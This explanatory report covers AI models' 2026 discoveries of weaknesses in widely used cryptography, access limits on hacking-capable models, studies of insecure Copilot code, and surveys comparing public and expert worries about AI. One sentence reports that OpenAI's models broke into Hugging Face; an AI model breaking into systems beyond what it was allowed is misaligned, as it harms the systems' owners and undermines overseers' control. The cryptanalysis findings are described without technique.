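Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, phone calls and messages to chatbots. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report still listed breaking encryption as something AI systems couldn't do because they lacked the precise numerical reasoning, but ten months later that judgement needs revising.

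On 2 December, three American agencies announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly, and eight large technology companies backed the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA, the agency responsible for codes.

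*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the lack of detail in the government's encryption warnings led to panic on X. Christopher Soghoian, who specialises in privacy and security, thinks the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also wants NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards, to explain the warnings instead of the NSA. Specialists interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new standards soon.

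Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had independently discovered flaws in some of the methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed as long as the methods have. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are keeping the techniques their researchers used secret.

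A weakness in an encryption method can be serious even if nobody can use it to read messages today. Suppose breaking a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a mathematical shortcut cuts this to 2¹⁰⁰. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a better shortcut cut it to 2⁸⁰, the same machine would need two weeks. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how far the new findings reduce the number of steps. An eavesdropper can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the attack improves, which is a good reason to replace a weakened method early.

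The announcement followed earlier results that Anthropic had published in full. In July it reported that Mythos Preview had helped its researchers weaken HAWK, a digital signature method under consideration as a post-quantum standard. The model also improved attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and attacks on fewer rounds don't break the full version. Neither result affected a system in use.

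The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought that this "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing replacements and can discard weak candidates before anyone depends on them. His optimism depended on AI not undermining all the hard mathematical problems that encryption needs. The December findings don't undermine all of those problems, but they concern systems that people already depend on.

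The two companies argue that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Soghoian agrees that telling AI laboratories to stop would be unwise. But he says, citing Reuters, that the NSA has already halted the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work.

### Who gets the strongest models

Companies now limit access to some of their models' hacking capabilities. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its most powerful capabilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

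The delay is meant to let defenders find flaws first. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and its maker uses a model that finds 45 of them. If attackers later get the same model, they will probably miss mostly the same five. If they have an equally good model that misses different flaws, they may find four or five of those left, and they need only one. The benefit of a head start therefore depends partly on whether the two models miss the same flaws, which nobody has established for the strongest models.

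Restricting access also has drawbacks. A hospital's IT staff may need the same help as a criminal, and a model that refuses every question about hacking is less useful to them. Criminals can also run open models on their own machines, where no company can see what they ask. These models are some months behind the best ones, so restrictions do little more than delay misuse.

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, describes using AI to harden systems and detect threats as well as to find flaws. AI can monitor a network for unusual behaviour overnight, when a small company has nobody on duty, and can help rewrite old programs more securely. But organisations still have to act on what it finds. A patch doesn't protect an organisation that hasn't installed it, and publishing the patch shows attackers where to look. The NCSC saw only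 a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, and expected a divide between organisations that keep up and a large number that don't.

Most of the advice from the Five Eyes agencies is familiar. They tell organisations to install updates faster, replace unsupported software, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, and limit who can log in to important systems. These measures work against attackers whether or not they use AI.

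### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that the number of serious attacks has not tracked AI progress. The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, or about four a week, up from 89 the year before. The rate was still about four a week in April 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The agency traced most of the incidents to hostile governments, which had skilled hackers long before ChatGPT, and did not attribute the earlier rise or the later plateau to AI.

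AI has mostly sped up existing kinds of attack, and much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the threat. Phishing already worked well in 2021, before generative AI was widely used, which suggests that bad grammar was not the main obstacle for criminals.

These arguments are good reasons to doubt claims that AI has already caused a crime wave, but they are weaker as predictions. The figure of four major incidents a week counts large break-ins that the NCSC dealt with, so it would barely change if twice as many pensioners lost their savings to well-written scam emails. The plateau was also reported in April, before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

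Early posters were about right on phishing, which officials and researchers soon took seriously. They overstated what a beginner could do with malware in 2022 and 2023. They probably understated the risk of AI finding security flaws, which was not among the leading topics in these Twitter studies but was the NCSC's main concern by 2025. Hardly anyone expected later models to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

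### What programmers say about Copilot

The best study of worries about AI-written code is *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 14,253 posts and comments about GitHub Copilot from Reddit, the discussion site Hacker News, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's technical questions. Searching for 266 security-related words narrowed these to 3,360, and further filtering and reading left 383, written between June 2021 and March 2025. Of these, 193 came from Reddit, 170 from Hacker News and only 20 from Stack Overflow.

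BERTopic sorted the 383 into 11 groups, which the researchers combined into four concerns:

| Concern | Typical worry |
|---|---|
| Training data | Copilot repeats a company's private code or a password, or somebody plants bad code for it to learn |
| Insecure suggestions | Copilot proposes code with a known type of flaw |
| Licences | Copied code breaks the terms its author set |
| Trust and dependence | Programmers stop checking, or never learn how |

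The study describes training data as the most common concern in one passage and insecure suggestions in another. The shares it reports for each website better support insecure suggestions. By a rough calculation, they imply about three times as many comments on insecure suggestions as on training data.

The search also influenced the result. For Reddit, the researchers kept only comments containing "violate", "privacy", "insecure", "leak", "trust" or "security". This search would miss a programmer's comment that Copilot's login page could be hacked but find one saying they didn't trust Copilot, so it's unsurprising that trust became one of the four concerns. For the other two sites, one author labelled every candidate and then looked again wherever ChatGPT disagreed. The very high kappas of 0.91 and 0.94 seem to have been calculated after this second look, and they are weak evidence of how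 well two people would have agreed independently.

The comments are often well informed. One Reddit user expected Copilot to suggest code "because it's common rather than good", which is a fair description of what a model learns from public examples. Another worried that "It writes bad code with confidence." Stack Overflow users mostly posted corrected code rather than opinions, and their tone was close to neutral. On the other two sites, comments about trust and dependence were the most negative, even more than those about unsafe code.

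### How often AI-written code is unsafe

A program can do everything its user asks and still be unsafe. For example, a shop might want a page where customers look up their orders by typing their name. The page may work for every honest customer, but if the code passes the input straight to the database, a stranger can type a command instead of a name and get everyone's orders. The shopkeeper won't notice this flaw by trying out the page.

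Researchers usually count such flaws by giving a model tasks in which a well-known mistake is easy to make, then checking the results with software or by hand. In the best-known early test, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of Copilot's programs contained a dangerous type of weakness. The tasks were deliberately risky, so this rate doesn't apply to everything Copilot wrote. Fu and colleagues looked at Copilot code in real projects and found security flaws in about 30% of the samples. That figure is closer to ordinary use, but security scanners also raise false alarms, and some flaws in a small hobby project could never hurt anyone.

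People write unsafe code too, and comparisons between them and AI tools are less one-sided than the posts. Asare and colleagues took 153 cases where a human programmer had introduced a vulnerability and had Copilot write the same code. It repeated the human's flaw about 33% of the time and wrote the corrected version about 25% of the time. Copilot did better than the original programmers, but the researchers had chosen only cases where those programmers had failed.

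Experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI assistants lead people to write less secure code. Perry and colleagues at Stanford found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe it was secure. In a study of 58 students by Sandoval and colleagues, those with an assistant made serious security mistakes at a rate at most about 10% higher than those without. The tasks differed, and both studies used early models, so they don't establish how much an assistant harms security. The overconfidence in the Stanford study matches what many Copilot users feared.

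Newer models wrote working code much more often, but for some years their code did not become much safer. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models tasks that could be solved safely or unsafely, and 45% of the answers were unsafe. Larger and newer models did no better overall. Veracode sells tools that check code, which is a reason for caution, but an academic test called BaxBench had a similar result that year. In that test, models wrote the part of web applications that runs on the server, and about half of the working applications could be broken into.

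Those tests came before the models of 2026, which are far better at finding flaws. It should help that programmers can have these models inspect code before anybody uses it. Even older models introduced fewer weaknesses when researchers had them criticise and improve their own work, though they still left passwords written into the code. But somebody has to ask for the check, and a person who can't program and just wants a booking page may not know to ask.

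The amount of code matters as well as its quality. Suppose people and models both leave one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines. A company that wrote 100,000 lines a year had ten new flaws to find. If it now produces a million lines a year with AI, it has 100, and its programmers must check ten times as much code. They can do that only if checking speeds up as much as writing. Checking is the part of the job most likely to fall behind, as the Copilot users who worried about colleagues accepting suggestions unread recognized.

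## Where the public and experts agree and differ

Social media users and experts have seldom answered the same questions, so it takes some guesswork to tell whether they disagree. For example, a programmer might complain about Copilot on Reddit while a security agency publishes a threat assessment. A few studies have asked the public and people who work on AI the same questions, which makes comparison easier, but the results depend heavily on who counts as an expert.

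### Pew's two surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on two surveys that Pew carried out in 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from 12 to 18 August, and put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts from 14 August to 31 October. It drew the adults from a panel that it recruits mainly by picking home addresses at random, and weighted their answers to match the population.

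The experts were much more positive about AI than the public on general questions. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. In addition, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

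The groups are much closer on most questions that name a harm. Pew asked how concerned people were about seven harms. These are the shares who answered "extremely" or "very" (Pew rounds each answer, so a total can be a point out):

| Worry | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of people's personal information | 70% | 59% |
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
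| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The public and experts share the same top three concerns, two of which, impersonation and misuse of data, bear directly on fraud and privacy. Experts are most concerned about wrong information, followed by impersonation and misuse of data, and are far less concerned about job loss. A majority of both groups is highly concerned about misuse of data, but 40% of the public is extremely concerned, compared with 27% of experts.

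The public's answers span 23 points, while the experts' span 45. Perhaps experts distinguish better between likely and unlikely harms. It's also possible that people who are uneasy about AI in general say they are "very concerned" about every harm a pollster lists, in which case the public's 70% for data misuse partly reflects general unease.

Education was one of the wider gaps between the public and experts. Pew asked half of each group what effect AI would have on American schools over the next 20 years. Among the public, 24% expected a positive effect and 34% a negative one, compared with 61% and 20% of experts. The question is so broad that a parent who expects both better lesson plans and more cheating has to combine them into one answer. The comparison includes no questions about cheating or hacking.

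Pew drew its 1,013 experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as engineering, so some of the experts probably study schools, privacy or security. But Pew selected them for their work on AI, which doesn't by itself give them special knowledge of how teenagers learn.

Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession. This matters because 68% of male experts expected AI to be good for schools, compared with 42% of female experts, and the published totals imply that almost three-quarters of the expert respondents were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 55% instead of 61%, which is still more than twice the public's share.

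Despite the experts' optimism about the technology, many of them shared the public's concerns about how it is controlled. In their own lives, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more say over how AI is used. Majorities of both groups (58% and 56%) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and 59% and 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly.

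### A gloomier survey

AI specialists elsewhere are not always so positive. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) report a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI). Most respondents lived in Europe. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the future, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect, though the rise among practitioners amounts to only about four people.

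Education was again one of the areas where the groups differed most. In those areas, practitioners were roughly two to four times as likely as the public to see a benefit. Among the public, 56% saw no net benefit in any listed area, compared with 21% of practitioners. Both groups viewed AI's effect on the reliability of information most negatively, which matches the top worry of Pew's experts.

The public and practitioners also differed on consent. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Only 4% of the public were in favour, compared with 31% of practitioners, though most practitioners (64%) were opposed. The question was about copyright, but collecting public web pages for training also picks up forum posts and old home addresses, so the answers probably give some indication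 of attitudes to privacy as well.

Practitioners know more about AI than the public, but among respondents who used it in their jobs, 55% of practitioners did so entirely without their employer's endorsement, compared with 43% of the public. Some practitioners may work for employers with no AI policy. Others may run models on their own machines, which is safer than pasting a client's file into a chatbot.

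Loakman and Lin point out that Pew's study covered only Americans and relied on members of a survey panel. Their own sample has more serious weaknesses. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit, industry contacts and a website where people answer each other's surveys, and 30% of their public respondents worked in technology. People who volunteer for a survey about AI tend to have strong opinions, which probably helps explain why 83% of their public respondents were negative, while 35% of Pew's expected a negative effect on the country. Their survey is decent evidence that practitioners are less pessimistic than the public, but poor evidence of the size of the difference.

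### When the experts are the cautious ones

The experts Pew surveyed were most optimistic about medicine, where 84% expected AI to do good, compared with 44% of the public. *Public Versus Academic Discourse on ChatGPT in Health Care* compares tweets with writing by scholars and health professionals, and there the public is more hopeful.

The researchers collected 6,138 tweets about ChatGPT and health care, posted between December 2022 and March 2023. They labelled 71% as neutral and set them aside, because many mixed praise with criticism and were hard to interpret. A topic model sorted the remaining 1,806 tweets into eight topics, which the team then compared with published articles. The team drew the expert views from its own reading of the literature, without a survey or a systematic count of the opinions expressed.

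Twitter users and scholars shared many concerns. Both complained that chatbots state errors confidently and show gender bias, for example by making doctors men and nurses women. Both also worried about patients' data. One Twitter user told people to treat anything they give OpenAI as if they were posting it on their public Facebook page, and scholars warned that people seeking help might reveal sensitive facts about themselves and their carers.

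The public and experts differed on what chatbots could safely do. Of the tweets about using ChatGPT to analyse symptoms and suggest treatments, 93% were positive. Researchers found it mostly accurate on common subjects but poor on specialised ones, a distinction missing from the tweets. Tweets about mental health were split almost evenly, and supporters liked being able to talk to a chatbot at any hour and at low cost. Scholars wrote mostly about the dangers, including isolation, leaks of private information, and a chatbot's tendency to underestimate the risk of suicide.

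The team concludes that academic literature deserves more weight than public opinion on these matters. That is reasonable for questions a patient on Twitter cannot check, such as how often ChatGPT gets a rare diagnosis right. It is less convincing for the claim, which the team found throughout the literature, that AI cannot replace health workers, because this is a forecast and some of the people making it are health workers. Tweeters were more inclined to expect replacement, and models have improved greatly since early 2023.

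Specialists in AI were therefore more hopeful than the public about medicine, and specialists in medicine were more cautious than the public about chatbots.

### American opinion in 2026

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited in June 2026. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. It has stayed within two points of 52% since.

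The public is most one-sided about privacy. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of adults said AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. That 50-point margin was wider than the 35-point margin for job creation.

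Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac University poll in which a growing majority thought AI would do harm in education. In the same poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac repeated that question in September, and 53% gave the same answer.

Hacking came out ahead of every other danger in an October poll for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos. Its interviewers questioned 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each outcome:

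| Outcome | Saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The poll came three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and two months after more than 100 companies warned of coming attacks. That news probably contributed to the public's concern, though a single poll can't show a rise. The third row is loosely related to the worry about learning, since it is about people who can no longer manage without AI. That row's figure was higher among adults under 50 (67%).

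The wording about hacking doesn't distinguish criminals who use AI from AI systems that attack on their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about that distinction in September, and more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). Most Americans would apparently recognise the security agencies' main scenario, in which AI makes human attackers faster.

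Young adults are the heaviest users of ChatGPT and also the most negative about AI. ABC News reports that 65% of people under 30 call AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, particularly among the young. Pew's question covers only the balance between excitement and concern, so its result could have stayed at 52% despite such a shift.

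### What polls catch and posts miss

The public appears far more worried about security and privacy in polls than in social media posts. About one post in eighty on r/ChatGPT deals with security or privacy, yet seven in ten adults expect AI to make their information less secure. These figures are compatible because polls ask everyone about the subject, including people who would never have raised it themselves, and agreeing takes no effort. Someone can tell a pollster they are extremely worried about data misuse and still describe their medical symptoms to a chatbot.

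Surveys and tweets showed opposite trends in 2023. Between December 2022 and summer 2023, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in Pew's surveys. Koonchanok and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT tweets that were negative fell over almost the same months. Most of the people tweeting were interested enough to try ChatGPT and talk about it, but most Americans knew AI only from the news, which in spring 2023 included an open letter calling for a pause in its development. Even in summer 2024, only a third of Americans had ever used a chatbot, and 28% had heard nothing about chatbots.

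Posts are the better source on cheating because the questions in national polls are about "education", which could mean anything from AI tutors to teachers' jobs. Polls are good for estimating how many people are worried, but these results can't show that many students fear a false accusation more than they fear their classmates' cheating. The same is true of privacy, where a figure of 71% includes people who fear hackers, advertisers, the police or all of them.

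### Dread and the unknown

The best-known explanation of why lay people and experts judge risks differently comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarised his research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while risk specialists ranked it twentieth. The specialists ranked X-rays seventh, while the League's members ranked them twenty-second.

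The specialists' rankings followed estimated deaths per year. Lay people could estimate deaths tolerably well when Slovic's team asked them to, but their judgments of risk also depended on other qualities, mainly how much they dreaded a hazard and how unknown it seemed. Dread is strongest for hazards that people can't control, didn't choose, and think could kill many at once or threaten future generations. Hazards seem more unknown when they are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

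Chatbots rarely cause deaths, so applying Slovic's idea of dread to them is a stretch, but it fits some of the evidence. Break-ins at banks and hospitals are dreadful in his sense, since one attack can hit thousands of people who did nothing to invite it. That would explain why hacking tops the October poll. The public and experts may not disagree on this subject. At about the same time as the poll, the agencies that handle attacks were telling organisations they had "months" to prepare. The two groups ended up similarly alarmed, the public by news and the specialists by tests of what the models can do.

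Privacy fits the second quality well, because users can't see what happens to a conversation on a company's server, and any harm may come years later without the victim learning its source. Cheating fits Slovic's account poorly, because it is old and well understood, and people don't dread it as they dread a reactor accident. The loss of learning is a better match, because it would be slow to appear and would fall on the next generation. Slovic's account therefore suggests that the public should worry more about students learning less than about students cheating, but none of these polls has tested this.

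Recent trends count against the simpler theory that people fear AI because they haven't used it. Chatbot use among American adults has grown a lot since 2024, while the share more concerned than excited has only moved from 51% to 52%. Under-30s use ChatGPT more than older adults do, but like AI less. The theory could still be true of some individuals, if new users become less worried while everyone else becomes more so. But daily use makes people familiar with only part of the technology. For example, a person can use ChatGPT every day for two years without learning how long OpenAI keeps their messages.

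### Who gets hurt and who benefits

People also judge a risk by who will suffer from it. In Pew's comparison, the gap in concern between the public and experts is widest for job loss (31 points) and loss of human connection (20 points). Many AI researchers may expect to keep their own jobs. The gap is narrower for impersonation (13 points) and misuse of data (11 points), which threaten AI researchers as much as anyone else. Bias does not fit this pattern. The experts were mostly men, and three-quarters of them said that AI designers take men's views into account, yet they were as worried about bias as the public was.

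Much public worry about generative AI is on behalf of other people. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 40% of Americans saw it as very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and only 23% for themselves. Concern about schools can easily be of this kind, since people with no children in school may still have firm views on homework. But most people seem to worry about their own privacy, since Pew's 71% is the share who expect *their own* information to become less secure.

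The public and experts differ even more on AI's benefits than on its harms. In 2024, 76% of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to help them personally more than it harmed them, compared with 24% of the public, while another 33% of the public didn't know. Loakman and Lin suspect that AI practitioners have a conflict of interest, because AI jobs pay well and faster progress helps their careers. Their figures on training without consent support this, since practitioners would otherwise have to ask for permission.

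Pew's breakdown by employer allows a rough test of whether salaries from AI companies explain experts' optimism. If they did, university experts should resemble the public, but 75% of them expected to benefit, close to the 80% in private companies. The two groups differed much more in how far they trusted companies. About 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in business. An expert's employer seems to affect their trust in companies more than their view of the technology. University researchers also gain from AI through grants and prestige, so the test doesn't fully rule out self-interest.

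Financial interest can also encourage alarm. Companies that sell security tools do better when customers fear hackers, and companies that sell AI detectors do better when universities fear cheating. Teachers have a weaker incentive towards alarm, since they gain little from students' use of chatbots and have to mark the results.

### What each group sees at work

Daily experience probably explains views on cheating better than dread or money does. Professors and schoolteachers read suspicious essays every week and hear about others from colleagues. They rarely notice students who use a chatbot to check their understanding and then write their own work, which is one reason lecturers overestimate how much their students use chatbots. Students are the ones accused of cheating. AI researchers who no longer teach may have neither experience, and when a pollster asks about schools, they may think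 of the best tutoring program they have seen demonstrated.

Experts also find chatbots more useful than the public does. Nearly all of Pew's experts (98%) had used one in 2024, and 61% of those found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. The same familiarity makes them more worried about inaccurate information, the only harm on Pew's list that troubled them more than it did the public, because people who test models for a living see many wrong answers that an ordinary user would accept.

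A small group of specialists has the most direct view of privacy and security problems because they handle break-ins, read court orders or run the servers, but neither survey singles them out. Most social media posters have never knowingly suffered a leak, and most AI researchers haven't investigated one, so when these two groups disagree about data misuse, neither is relying much on direct experience.

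### Misinformed, or too close

Some researchers think the public and experts differ mainly because the public knows too little. There is plenty of evidence that the public has gaps in its knowledge. Some social media users have believed that chatbots track their phones, and some interviewees have believed that closing a browser deletes a chat. In 2024, 79% of the experts Pew surveyed thought that people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults said that they did. The experts' answer is probably closer to the truth, because AI also sorts email, recommends films and screens card payments without users being told. Loakman and Lin want the public to become better informed about AI, but they also want practitioners to talk more to people outside the industry.

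Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Loakman and Lin found no statistically significant difference between public respondents who worked in technology and those who didn't. Attitudes also shift for reasons unconnected with knowledge. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency changed hands in between, and a loss of knowledge about AI is unlikely to explain the Democrats' shift. The public and the experts also agree on several points, including the need for more control and the danger of data misuse.

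The opposite view is that experts are too close to the technology to judge it. They chose to work on it, most expect to gain from it, and they use it more skilfully than the people it may harm. Schools are the best example. Most of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to improve schools, but they answered before most of the large trials had published results. Those results have ranged from solid gains to real losses, and education bodies are now wary of general-purpose chatbots. The public's doubts about AI in schools look at least as well founded as the experts' confidence.

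However, being close to the technology hasn't made experts uniformly complacent. Roughly half of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's study thought AI was bad for society, and most of Pew's experts wanted the government to do more about AI. People close to the technology also found the recent weaknesses in encryption, which outsiders had not suspected.

Better information would probably shift the public's worries more than reduce them. A user who learns that a model is unlikely to repeat her chats to a stranger can worry less about that. If she also learns that deleting her history may not remove chats a reviewer has read, and that her old shared links may still be public, she has two new worries, though she can fix the links the same day.
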